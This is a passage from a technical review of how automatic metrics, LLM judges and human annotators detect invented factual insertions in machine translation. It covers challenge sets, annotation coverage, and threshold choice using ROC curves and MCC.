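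A judge's mistakes can also spread to other systems through training. The translation team at the AI company Cohere found that an error detector trained only on human labels was barely better than its baseline, possibly because the labels were inconsistent. The team instead used a strong LLM judge to label real translation errors (*North Small Translate*, 2026). If that judge misses plausible additions, the new detector will learn to miss them too. Using a different LLM for the final check reduces the risk of shared mistakes, but only if it wasn't trained on the first one's output.

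### Running the judge twice

An LLM can return different error lists for the same translation, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Tencent's team measured the effect by having TransRubric score 651 Chinese–English and English–Chinese translations ten times each. On average, each translation's scores had a standard deviation of 3.3 points out of 100. When ten human annotators each scored the translations once, the average standard deviation was 15.6 points.

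That comparison somewhat favours the LLM, because ten people disagree for reasons that don't apply to one judge run ten times. A judge can also be consistently wrong. TransRubric chose the same translation as the experts in 59.9 per cent of pairs, while the annotators averaged 54.7 per cent.

Setting the temperature to zero, as Kim and colleagues did, makes a judge's output more repeatable but not more accurate. Another option is to run the judge several times and combine the results, because a single run misses some of the errors that the same judge can find. A newer version of GEMBA scores each segment ten times. Popov and colleagues had Claude merge the lists from three runs of the same LLM, which raised recall from 51.5 per cent for a single run to 57.0 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

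## How far human annotations can serve as the yardstick

Developers use human error marks both to train most detectors and to grade them, so errors that the annotators missed can distort both steps.

Suppose a long translation contains ten invented details and the annotator marks four of them. One detector flags only those four, so its F1 against the annotations is 1. Another flags the same four plus four that the annotator missed. It has found twice as many invented details, but its precision is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67. If a quality score were trained on these annotations, six of the invented details in its training data would carry no penalty.

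### Half a minute or six minutes

For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, 13 professional translators re-annotated 3,976 English–Russian segments from WMT 2024, translated by seven of the best systems and one human. The translators had degrees in linguistics or translation, had passed an editing test that required them to check context and facts, and worked without time pressure. Under the study's own scheme, RATE, they marked each error, assigned it a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and then scored accuracy and fluency separately.

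A larger in-house group of native Russian speakers with advanced English annotated the same material with the ESA scheme. They didn't need a translation degree.

| Annotators | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Share of the translators' errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 21% |
| In-house group, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 52% |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | |

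Some of the missing marks were for serious errors. WMT's annotators marked 0.22 major errors per segment, while the translators graded 1.74 errors at severity 4 or 5. The in-house group found five times as many errors as WMT's annotators with nearly the same instructions, so who annotates and how long they take may matter more than the scheme. The study can't separate these causes, because no group used both schemes.

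In the other direction, the translators' marks covered 90 per cent of WMT's. This suggests that WMT's annotators mostly marked real errors, but the figure is inflated because any segment where they marked nothing counts as fully covered. They marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment, so at least 35 per cent of segments must have had no marks. In the segments they did mark, average coverage can't have exceeded about 85 per cent. The same rule inflates this study's figures for xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA-MQM, which covered 81 to 85 per cent of WMT errors.

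The professional translators' list isn't complete either. It covered only 65 per cent of the errors that the in-house group marked, and the linguists in the ORBIT test found less than half of the errors that their fellow linguists marked. Some of these differences are matters of taste, but whether a translation has invented a fact shouldn't be.

RATE puts additions in the same category as overly specific translations. The translators marked 0.09 cases in this category per segment, about 2 per cent of all their marks, with an average severity of 3.65. RATE doesn't report how many of these cases WMT's annotators had missed.

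### What a perfect detector would score

In the WMT 2023 data that Almaghout and colleagues analyzed, human annotators agreed less on additions (the F1 of 0.26 given earlier) than on omissions (0.36). If annotators never mark correct text as an addition, and each independently notices a share r of the real additions, then scoring one annotator against another gives a precision and recall of r, and therefore an F1 of r. Under these assumptions, an F1 of 0.26 would mean that each annotator notices about a quarter of the additions.

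A perfect detector would find everything the annotator marked, for a recall of 1. But only 26 per cent of its flags would match a mark, so its F1 would be

2 × 0.26 × 1 ÷ (0.26 + 1) = 0.41

Real annotators also disagree about labels, and one may mark an added phrase such as "at six hospitals" as a mistranslation rather than an addition. They may therefore notice more than a quarter of additions. Even so, a low F1 on additions could come from a poor detector, poor annotation or both.

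Almaghout and colleagues also collected two rounds of professional MQM annotation on multi-paragraph web texts in 70 language pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. By convention, 0.667 is the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement on overall scores was generally well below that, and for English–Hindi and English–Thai it was close to zero or negative. In both pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed far better with one round than the other, which suggests that the other round was faulty. LLMs could help find such problems, but an LLM would also agree with one round if it made the same mistakes as that round's annotators.

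High agreement between annotators can be misleading too. In the WMT 2025 data, annotators of English to Egyptian Arabic translations had an alpha above 0.90. About 60 per cent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variety. LLMs failed to follow this instruction and gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right. A drift detector that found no change in meaning would have been correct, but the human scores would have counted against it.

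### Documents mixed from several translators

Annotators can also notice a problem that their annotations don't record. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* tested this with documents assembled from the work of different translators. The sentences were in order and the content was complete, but style and terminology could change from one segment to the next. Korean verbs show the level of politeness, and in one mixed passage they went from plain to formal-polite to informal-polite over three consecutive segments.

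The experiment used 3,070 English–Korean translations from WMT 2025, by nine systems and one human translator. The annotators were ten professional translators, and two of them judged each translation in each of three settings: alone, in a coherent document by one translator, and in a mixed document. This produced 18,420 judgments. The annotators didn't know that some documents were mixed, but they had instructions to mark inconsistent terms, shifts in formality and breaks in logic.

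| | Alone | Coherent document | Mixed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ESA score | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors marked | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors marked | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Time per segment | 76 seconds | 61 seconds | 56 seconds |

In statistical tests, scores for coherent and mixed documents were equivalent to within three points. Annotators didn't mark more errors near the joins. The translators ranked similarly in both settings, although the uncertainty was too large for this result to meet the study's threshold for agreement.

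The inconsistencies were noticeable. Three other raters compared 102 pairs of matching passages, with one coherent and one mixed passage in each pair, and chose the one that read like the work of a single consistent translator. They picked the coherent passage in 87.3 per cent of trials. The study's explanation is that ESA attaches every score and mark to a single segment, so annotators have no good place to record a problem with the whole document.

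Fourteen automatic metrics also failed to distinguish the documents. This was almost inevitable for six of them, because they score each segment without using the surrounding text. The other eight use more context, so their failure is more informative. However, the document version of xCOMET could process only the first 512 tokens. Two document versions of MetricX passed the equivalence test only with a margin of 3 points, six times the margin for the ordinary versions. They rated the mixed documents slightly better, by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

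These results concern consistency and provide almost no evidence about factual accuracy. Mixing segments doesn't change the average number of invented facts, so even an annotator who caught every one could give mixed and unmixed documents the same score. But the results weaken the case for using human marks to test whether a detector finds errors that spread across sentences, such as the three different words for the Great Wall in the Portuguese translation. A detector that flags such an inconsistency may get no credit if the annotators didn't mark it.

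The experiment covers one language pair, one annotation scheme and one rather extreme kind of inconsistency, and two literary texts supplied 45 per cent of the judgments. MQM with explicit categories for document-level errors might do better.

### Starting from a machine's list

One way to find more errors is to have annotators correct an existing list. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *MQM Re-Annotation* with professional translators and WMT 2023 news. Annotators started from their own earlier marks, another person's or an automatic system's, without being told which. The automatic marks came from GEMBA-MQM, running on GPT-4, and a fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro.

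| Starting list | Chinese–English: deleted | Chinese–English: added | English–German: deleted | English–German: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 10.9% | 30.1% | 10.2% | 41.0% |
| Another person's | 25.3% | 59.2% | 20.9% | 54.6% |
| Automatic | 28.7% | 173.8% | 24.9% | 202.1% |

The percentages are relative to the number of marks on the starting list. When people reviewed their own work, roughly a quarter to a third of the marks on the final list were new. A professional making a single careful pass therefore misses errors that they would accept as errors on a second look.

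The automatic error lists made annotation more consistent but don't seem to have helped these professionals find many more errors. People working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. When people corrected an automatic list instead, their total was about 2.5 times the automatic count for Chinese–English and 2.8 times for English–German. Their marks agreed slightly better with annotations that people had checked twice, and the work took 2 to 12 per cent less time.

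Less thorough annotators may gain more from AI assistance. Almaghout and colleagues describe an earlier ESA experiment in which it raised the number of marks from 0.5 to 1.6 per segment, though some of the extra marks could be AI mistakes that nobody deleted. That experiment also saved 24 per cent of the budget by filtering out segments that the AI considered free of errors. This filtering is unsuitable for detecting factual insertions, because no person would check a segment if the AI had missed an invented detail in it and judged it free of errors.

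To see whether annotators trust the error marks they are given too much, Riley and colleagues added false marks to one document per language pair. They labeled as major errors random stretches of one or two tokens that three annotators had left unmarked. On average, annotators kept 12.8 per cent of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8 per cent in English–German. The medians were lower, at 8.8 and 13.5 per cent, because a few annotators kept far more than the rest, including one in English–German who kept 78.8 per cent.

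Random false marks are probably easier to reject than an LLM's plausible ones, so this test may understate the problem. It also doesn't measure whether annotators miss invented details because they aren't on the list.

### Several translations side by side

Contrastive ESA, the side-by-side annotation scheme used for WMT's 2026 human scores, might also help annotators miss fewer errors. Zouhar and colleagues expected that spotting an error in one translation would help annotators find it in others, and that reading the source once for several translations would save time.

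They tested the scheme with professional translators on English–Japanese texts from WMT 2025:

| Translations shown | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Average gap between two annotators' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 1.9 | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 1.3 | 19.0 points |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 1.5 | 17.0 points |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 1.6 | 19.0 points |

The paper recommends showing annotators three translations together, which reduced annotation time by 31 per cent and gave the closest agreement between annotators. Showing a stronger translation lowered the others' scores by only about half a point, so the comparison had little effect on fairness. But annotators marked fewer errors with three translations than with one, so the test doesn't show that they miss fewer errors. They may have left out trivial complaints or read less closely.

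Insertions should be easier to spot when annotators compare several translations of the same source. If two translations mention only the 240 patients and a third adds six hospitals, the annotator has a reason to check the source. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would disappear if all the translations added the same invented detail.

The new instructions probably also help. They require annotators to highlight unsupported extra text and mark it as major, whereas the older ESA instructions explained how to mark missing content but not additions. In a smaller test that still showed one translation at a time, the new instructions and interface raised marked errors from 2.8 to 3.5 per segment.

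Under WMT's 2026 grading, a detector is still penalized for correctly flagging an insertion that the annotator missed. Major errors carry more weight, so the penalty is largest when the detector correctly calls the insertion a major error, as with the six hospitals. Annotators also mark errors that don't change the meaning. WMT gave translators instructions on matters such as formality and glossary terms, and a translation that ignores them contains an error under WMT's rules.

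*In the Blind* reports that the published 2026 data contain 561,481 error marks, of which 49.1 per cent are major and none has a category. Only 19.2 per cent of the translated segments had more than one round of annotation. The rest had no second round that could show what the first annotator missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves.

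## Tests with planted errors: are small factual insertions caught?

When researchers plant an error, they know its location and type, so they can tell when a detector misses it. They can also make as many examples of a rare error as they need. The biomedical data behind the AskQE test contained only 44 additions, whereas ACES, a large collection of planted translation errors, has 999.

ACES is a contrastive test in which each example pairs a good translation with one that contains a known type of error. Each example also includes a reference, which reference-free detectors don't receive. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* that in many pairs the good translation is also flawed and is only better than the incorrect one.

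If a detector gives both translations the same score, it fails the pair. ACES reports the result as

τ = (passes − failures) ÷ (passes + failures)

The value of τ ranges from −1 to 1, and the share of pairs passed is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.54 therefore means the detector passed 77 per cent of the pairs.

It is much easier for a metric to score the correct sentence above the damaged one in 77 per cent of pairs than to flag 77 per cent of the errors using a threshold. In the earlier invented distribution, correct sentences have a mean score of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Suppose an insertion lowers the score by 0.035 on average, but the drop varies so much that only 77 per cent of damaged sentences score below their originals. If the drops also follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.76 would catch about 19 per cent of the insertions and flag about five of 400 correct sentences.

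Planted errors can also differ from real ones. The detector that Vamvas and Sennrich trained on artificial additions did badly on real translations. A good result on planted errors is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, because a detector that misses an obvious planted addition is unlikely to find a subtle real one.

### Results by type of error

ACES has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Its addition and omission errors involve whole phrases, about the size of "at six hospitals". The sentences came from Wikipedia, and software created the errors using a translation model.

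Software made some translations too specific by replacing a noun with a narrower one, such as "car" with "BMW". It imitated hallucinated facts by changing numbers, names, months and units. For example, "Madonna" became "Garza" in a list of musicians who had influenced an album. The hallucination group also includes some nonsense words and a few real hallucinations. ACES classes only punctuation errors as fluency errors, such as missing commas or quotation marks in German translations of TED talks.

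Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023), in *ACES*, report how the metrics entered at WMT 2023 performed. These are the shares of pairs that five reference-free detectors passed:

| Detector | Additions | Omissions | Too-specific nouns | Numbers, names, dates, units | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 77% | 96% | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| CometKiwi XXL | 68% | 91% | 89% | 77% | 75% |
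| xCOMET, without a reference | 64% | 88% | 88% | 78% | 72% |
| MetricX-23, QE mode | 52% | 84% | 89% | 80% | 61% |
| GEMBA-MQM, GPT-4 | 52% | 64% | 73% | 65% | 51% |
| Random scores | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% | 46% |

Random scores fall below 50 per cent because some of them tie. MetricX and GEMBA-MQM were thus only slightly better than guessing on additions.

Every detector did worse on additions than on omissions, by 12 to 32 percentage points. This is the fairest comparison, because both come from the same texts and the same method. The other columns use different sentences and languages, so small differences between them mean little.

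The detectors did much better when an invented detail replaced a word than when it was added. Writing "BMW" instead of "car" introduces an unsupported detail, just as the six hospitals did, but four of the five detectors got 88 or 89 per cent of those pairs right. This is probably because a wrong noun leaves a source word without a proper translation, while an added phrase leaves everything in the source still translated.

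ACES has no separate score for negation. The closest evidence is Wang and Hu's experiment with "not", but it used a threshold, so its figures don't belong in the same table. The 2020 version of COMET-QE missed nearly all the Spanish reversals in that experiment. It also did badly on additions in the 2022 round of ACES, where it passed only 23 per cent of the pairs, so it usually scored the translation with the extra phrase at least as high as the one without it.

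More training data of the same kind helped only a little. Cometoid22 is a reference-free metric trained to reproduce the scores of COMET-22, which uses a reference. Each of its three versions was trained on more data than the last, and they passed 33, 35 and 37 per cent of the addition pairs. COMET-22 itself passed 65 per cent. Without the reference, Cometoid22 could detect omissions but not additions. Its latest version passed 85 per cent of the omission pairs.

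These percentages are less exact than they look. CometKiwi passed 68 per cent of the additions in 2022 and 77 per cent in 2023, although Moghe and colleagues list it as a metric that hadn't changed. They suspect that WMT's organizers prepared the text differently in the two years, particularly its quotation marks. A gap of a few points between two detectors is therefore no reason to choose one over the other.

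### What the early LLM judges missed

GEMBA-MQM did poorly partly because ties count as failures. A judge that lists no errors in either translation gives both the same score and so fails the pair. An earlier version, GEMBA-DA, asked an LLM for a score from 0 to 100 and got only seven different scores across the dataset. Without a reference, it passed only 10 per cent of the pairs that tested additions.

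Moghe and colleagues also measured the average difference between the scores of the good and incorrect translations. GEMBA-MQM looks far better on this measure, evidently because it deducts a lot when it detects an error. For a drift detector, I would still give more weight to the share of pairs passed, because a judge that finds no errors in either copy has missed the planted one, however much it deducts for the errors it detects elsewhere.

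Another part of ACES shows that GEMBA-MQM made more use of the source than the other metrics did. In one example, the source says that the air in a house was cooler than in an apartment. Both translations give a broken air conditioner as the reason, but one puts it in the apartment, which makes sense, and the other puts it in the house. The source includes this reason in only one version of the test. In the other, a detector can only judge which translation is more plausible.

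Adding the reason to the source raised GEMBA-MQM's success rate by 55 percentage points, CometKiwi's by 23, MetricX-23's by 14 and CometKiwi XXL's by 5. A small gain doesn't prove that a metric ignored the source, because a metric that already chose the plausible translation without the added reason had less room to improve. The experiment does show why plausibility is a poor test of faithfulness. When the source gives no reason, both translations contain an unsupported addition, yet ACES still labels the sensible one as good.

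Other test sets from the same period are smaller or narrower. DEMETR (2022) has about 31,000 examples translated into English from ten languages, with 35 kinds of planted error ranging from minor to critical. According to Moghe and colleagues, people checked every example, and metrics' performance varied as widely across error types as it did on ACES. SMAUG (632 examples) and the HWTSC set (721 examples), both from WMT 2022, each cover five kinds of critical change in meaning.

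### Whether fluency errors are easier to catch

Four of the five detectors in the table did better on punctuation than on additions, by 7 to 11 points, and the fifth, GEMBA-MQM, did about equally badly on both. All five did better on omissions than on punctuation, so the difficulty is with additions rather than with errors of meaning in general.

Deleting commas is also a poor way to simulate clumsy language, so these figures don't show how the same detectors would rank a stilted sentence against an invented detail. Some of the punctuation changes alter the meaning too. Removing the comma from "Let's eat, Grandma", for example, makes Grandma the object of "eat" instead of the person addressed.

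*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, for LLM judges that mark the faulty words. The planted fluency errors are wrong German pronouns. A mark counted if it contained the error and extended no more than three tokens beyond it on either side.

| Judge | Accuracy errors found | Pronoun errors found |
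|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 67% |
| LLaMA-4 | 36% | 47% |

These figures are for the researchers' own prompt. With the older GEMBA-ESA prompt, all three judges found a larger share of the pronoun errors than of the accuracy errors (82 and 70 per cent for Mistral-Large). The wording of the prompt can therefore change which type of error the judges catch more often. The accuracy errors span 20 languages and many types, and Thellmann and colleagues don't report additions separately.

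Together, the two studies provide some evidence that small insertions are harder to catch than surface errors when using learned quality scores. The evidence is too mixed to say whether this also holds for LLM judges.

### Marking the planted words

Moghe and colleagues made SPAN-ACES by marking the exact error in every ACES example, and the pronoun test uses a cleaned version of it. On the original version, the words a detector marked had to match the planted error exactly to count as correct. GEMBA-MQM had an F1 of 8.7 and xCOMET-XL had 10.6. The highest score, 26.9, came from a method that compares each translated word's vector with the words of both the source and a reference, much like a coverage check.

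That method also detected additions better with a reference. When it could use both the source and a reference, it marked more words in the damaged translation than in the good one in 80 per cent of the addition pairs. With only the source, it did so in 41 per cent. The underlying model, COMET-22, was the same in both cases but was trained to score translations with a reference, so the drop might be smaller for a model designed to work without one.

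The low F1 scores understate how well the detectors perform. A detector that marks "six hospitals" instead of "at six hospitals" gets no credit under exact matching. SPAN-ACES also labels only the planted error, so a detector loses precision if it correctly marks another error in the machine translation.

Thellmann and colleagues dealt with the second problem by moving each planted error into the human reference translation, which should have few errors of its own. They kept the 1,407 examples where the matching place was unambiguous. Allowing a few extra words around the error raised Mistral-Large's F1 on accuracy errors from 34 to 60, because many of its apparent misses were only disagreements about where an error begins and ends.

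The three judges in that test were far from the best available, even in early 2026. In a separate experiment, Thellmann and colleagues had professionals mark the errors in 225 DeepL translations of test questions, 25 in each of nine languages. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55 against their marks, compared with 0.28 for reference-free xCOMET-XXL, 0.23 for Mistral-Large and 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini. So a stronger judge would probably also find many more of the planted errors. However, each language had only one annotator, and a manual check of some examples found that GPT-5.2 still missed subtle differences in meaning.

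### More natural insertions

GPT-4o planted the errors in *XQ-MEval* (2026), and native speakers checked them. The test starts with 102 English sentences and their professional translations into Chinese, Japanese, Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian, French, Spanish, Sinhala and German. GPT-4o planted up to eight major errors in each translation: two additions, two omissions, two mistranslations and two stretches of untranslated English. The native speakers rejected any addition that didn't bring in new meaning. They kept 194 to 203 of the 204 possible additions in each language.

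These additions closely resemble the example of the six hospitals. According to one English sentence, poorly treated waste from a United Nations camp let bacteria into a tributary of Haiti's Artibonite River. The damaged German version adds that the bacteria also got "in andere Gewässer" (into other bodies of water). The addition is short and fluent, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

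But *XQ-MEval* reports its results by the number of errors in a sentence and leaves the comparison of error types to future work. The average scores in German show how the metrics respond as errors accumulate:

| Errors in the German sentence | CometKiwi (2022), higher is better | MetricX-23, QE mode, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.686 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.623 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.582 | 3.35 |
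| 5 | 0.539 | 4.21 |

Averaged over the nine languages, a second error lowers CometKiwi's score by 0.07. That is twice the drop of about 0.035 implied by Shayegh and colleagues' measurements for a major error in a real translation. The texts and languages differ, and annotation mistakes can make the effect of real errors look smaller, but the gap suggests that these planted errors are easier to detect on average than real ones. For instance, the additions include some obvious cases, such as a stretch of English in the middle of a Japanese sentence.

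The averages also show that one threshold won't work for every language. MetricX-23 gives Lao sentences with one error an average penalty of 2.71, the same as German sentences with three. A larger version of CometKiwi gives Sinhala sentences with two errors a better average score (0.64) than French sentences with one (0.61). A detector tuned on German would flag far more Lao translations than German ones of the same quality.

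The test largely excludes changed numbers, such as 240 patients becoming 420. For mistranslations, GPT-4o was prompted to give the phrase a different meaning rather than make simple swaps such as "1" for "2", which makes the errors more varied.

WMT's challenge sets are another source of new planted errors. Under the 2026 rules, researchers called "breakers" submit examples they expect detectors to get wrong. The organizers mix these with the rest of the evaluation data, and the teams that build detectors score everything together. The breakers then receive the scores and analyze the detectors' mistakes. Teams can't easily tune their detectors to examples they haven't seen, an advantage over ACES, whose data has been public since 2022.

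Breakers can also write examples for the task of identifying error-free segments, which is closer to real use than a contrastive test. An otherwise correct sentence with one invented detail would be an ideal example, because a detector that labels it error-free has missed the kind of factual insertion that matters here.

### Insertions that LLMs make themselves

Planted errors can't show how often translation systems invent facts. A figure that seems to answer this comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, a study by Tianjin University and Alibaba. It found hallucination rates from 33 to nearly 60 per cent for 16 of the 17 LLMs it tested, and 84 per cent for the other one, Seed-X-PPO-7B. These are not the rates a user would see, because of how the researchers chose the sentences:

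1. Four LLMs translated about four million English sentences into 11 languages, which gave some 16 million translations.
2. Three other LLMs checked each translation, and those that at least two of them flagged went forward.
3. Five professional linguists reviewed the flagged translations and sorted the real hallucinations by type.
4. The 5,435 translations that remained became the benchmark, HalloMTBench.

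Every source sentence in the benchmark had caused at least one LLM to hallucinate, so a rate of 33 per cent means that a model failed on a third of these unusually difficult sentences. The 5,435 confirmed cases are about one in 3,000 of the original translations, which is a rough lower estimate because the judges will have missed some hallucinations. When Wu and colleagues grouped the original data by length, the hallucination rate was highest, at about 0.24 per cent, for texts of fewer than 50 characters. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer texts.

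Many of the failures are also unlike factual insertions, because the benchmark counts untranslated text, endless repetition and output in the wrong language. Wrong-language output, which any language identifier can detect, made up 69 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's contributions, while additions made up 69 per cent of Qwen3-Max's.

Some of those additions are the kind a drift detector needs to find. The English sentence "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" was translated into Chinese with the added claim that the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. The rest of the translation is accurate. The model seems to have filled in a place where a Chinese speaker might buy the box, as a model might fill in hospitals for a clinical trial.

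To find additions, Wu and colleagues asked the judges directly whether the translation adds specific factual information that isn't in the source. When they ran the judges again on the finished benchmark, the judges agreed with the linguists on 93.7 per cent of the additions. But the same three judges had selected those translations in the first place, so the figure shows only that they usually repeat a correct verdict. It doesn't show how many additions they overlooked in the 16 million translations, or how often they flag a faithful one.

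Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the models tested, and both finished in the top three. They may be good translators, but if a judge tends to miss the kinds of hallucinations it produces itself, its measured hallucination rate will be too low.

Wu and colleagues built the benchmark because leading LLMs had almost stopped hallucinating on older ones, such as HalOmi from Dale and colleagues. The older kinds of failure are still common for languages with little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) looked at LLM translations into English from languages including Dinka and Kanuri. In many cases, the output for a whole set of medical conversations was invented. Some output had nothing to do with the source, some was unrelated but on topic, and some translated the sentence and then added content. The last kind is the most dangerous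 for a reader who can check only part of the text, because the correct part makes the rest more believable. The analysis was preliminary and gives no counts.

### One invented fact in a long document

None of these tests measures whether a detector can find a single plausible fact planted in a document of thousands of words. ACES and XQ-MEval use single sentences. MetaDocEval uses whole documents, but they are short and contain no planted facts. Performance on a 60-page report therefore has to be inferred, and the inference depends on the kind of detector.

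A detector that scores one sentence at a time gives a sentence with "at six hospitals" inserted the same score in a long report as in a short one. The results on additions should therefore apply to long reports too, provided that the software pairs source and translated sentences correctly. The chance of catching the insertion was probably low with the 2023 metrics, and a longer report also produces more false alarms.

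Sentence tests probably overstate how well an LLM catches insertions when it reads the whole document at once. Domhan and Zhu found that judges list fewer errors per document as the input grows, and an inserted phrase is easier to miss than a garbled one. Asking about each sentence in turn should bring results closer to the sentence tests. Today's strongest judges should do considerably better on those tests than GPT-4 did in 2023, given how far GPT-5.2 was ahead of GPT-4o-mini on real translations. But that comparison covers all kinds of error, and a judge can improve a great deal overall and still be weak at catching additions.

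Sentence tests also can't show whether a detector would mistake a distant passage about hospitals for support, because a single sentence contains no such passage. A coverage check on a whole document can make this mistake, and so could an LLM that searches the whole source for evidence. A detector could therefore pass every pair in ACES and still make this mistake on a whole document.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to build. Researchers could take a long translation that professionals have checked, insert one verified addition, and run the detector on both versions. They would record whether it flags the inserted words and how many other places it flags in each version. Repeating the test with the addition in different places and in documents of different lengths would show whether detection gets worse as the text grows. In some copies, the source should mention the same kind of detail elsewhere,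 to test whether the detector mistakes that mention for support for the addition.

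## From a flag to a decision

Most detectors give each segment a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold below which a person checks the segment.

### Choosing a threshold

Take the invented scores from earlier sections, where correct segments average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Suppose that segments with an inserted fact average 0.75 with the same spread, and that five of a report's 1,000 segments contain one. Four possible thresholds would give these average results:

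| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 89% | 10.6% | 4.5 | 105 | 4% | 0.18 |
| 0.784 | 80% | 5.0% | 4.0 | 50 | 7% | 0.23 |
| 0.760 | 60% | 1.2% | 3.0 | 12 | 20% | 0.34 |
| 0.735 | 35% | 0.2% | 1.8 | 2 | 47% | 0.40 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct segments that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.784, the detector finds four of the five insertions and flags 5 per cent of the 995 correct segments, which is about 50 false alarms. Only 4 of the roughly 54 flags, or 7 per cent, mark an insertion.

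The result depends heavily on how common the error is (the base rate). If the report had 50 insertions instead of five, 46 per cent of the flags would be right. Estimates of the real rate differ greatly. Tencent's team found omissions or additions in 21.2 per cent of 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model, and *Hy-MT3* reports that the new model cut that share by 74 per cent, to about 5.5 per cent. An LLM judge counted these errors, and many of them may be omissions. Wu and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in only about one in 3,000 translations.

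A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. This detector's curve passes through 80 per cent recall at 5 per cent false alarms, and through 60 per cent recall at 1.2 per cent. The area under the curve, the ROC AUC from earlier sections, is 0.96.

Suppose a better detector also finds four of the five insertions, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. It raises about five false alarms instead of 50, so 4 of its 9 flags, or 44 per cent, are right. If its scores also follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUC is 0.99. The AUC rises only from 0.96 to 0.99, but the flags are six times as likely to be right. Lowering the weaker detector's threshold to get the same false-alarm rate doesn't match this, because its recall falls to about 47 per cent.

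The last column of the table is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which summarizes all four possible outcomes in one number:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false flags, FN is the number of missed errors, and TN is the number of correct segments without a flag. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. With 4 correct flags, 50 false flags, 1 missed error and 945 correct segments without a flag, the MCC is 0.23. The better detector, with 5 false flags, scores 0.59.

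The threshold with the best MCC isn't always the best one to use. In the table, MCC peaks at about 0.735, where the detector finds fewer than two of the five insertions. A publisher who would rather read 50 correct sentences than print one invented fact should set the threshold higher.

### Segments that need no correction

WMT chose MCC as the main measure for its 2026 task on detecting error-free segments. The aim is to find translations that an organization can publish without correcting them. Entrants label each segment as error-free or not, without using a reference. A segment counts as error-free if its human score is at least 85 out of 100 and the annotators marked no error spans in it. Problems of style, formality or local convention also disqualify a segment.

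One of the task's baselines labels every segment as faulty. If most segments contain errors, this baseline has high accuracy, but its MCC is 0 by convention.

Faulty segments are probably common in this data. *In the Blind* reports 102,060 annotated items in the 2026 release, which works out to 5.5 error marks per item. A detector could therefore get a good MCC by rejecting clumsy or badly formatted segments while still labelling the sentence with the six hospitals error-free. The WMT results in *Hy-MT3* don't show whether a threshold can separate correct segments from faulty ones, because they measure how well judges predict scores.

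Entrants can also turn a list of errors into a label. Kim and colleagues count a segment as error-free only if no error remains after FACET merges its three passes. This rule is strict because one false alarm in any pass is enough to reject a good segment.

### When the right answer is uncertain

Human labels can miss errors, as the section on annotation showed, and in 2026 WMT's entrants also had to set their thresholds before they had seen labels from the new annotation scheme. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a way to choose a threshold under these conditions. Their system asks GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, to score each segment without listing errors. They developed it in three steps:

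1. They compared ROC curves for many prompts and models on English–Chinese and English–German data from earlier years, and discarded prompts that did no better than CometKiwi and xCOMET-XL.
2. For the remaining candidates, they plotted MCC against the threshold.
3. They preferred a candidate whose MCC stayed nearly level over a wide range of thresholds to one with a higher but narrower peak. Among similar candidates, they took the cheapest and fastest.

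Suppose one system has an MCC of 0.45 at a threshold of 85 but only 0.25 at 82 or 88, while another has about 0.40 anywhere from 80 to 90. If the new annotators are slightly stricter than the old ones, the best threshold will move by a few points. The first system could then lose nearly half its MCC, while the second will lose almost nothing.

If the curve is level, the threshold will tolerate small changes in how annotators score, but not a different mix of errors. Garland and Berger, who don't speak Northern Sámi, made a test set for it from 1,000 segments they treated as correct and 1,000 they damaged with random words, omissions, punctuation errors and pieces of source text. A threshold that works when half the segments are faulty will raise far too many false alarms when only five in 1,000 are. Users who want to find inserted facts should therefore set the threshold using documents like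 their own, in which insertions are about as rare as they expect them to be in practice.

### Reading a tenth of the text

If a reviewer has time for only part of a document, a ranking is more useful than a fixed threshold. The reviewer starts with the worst-scoring passage and stops when time runs out.

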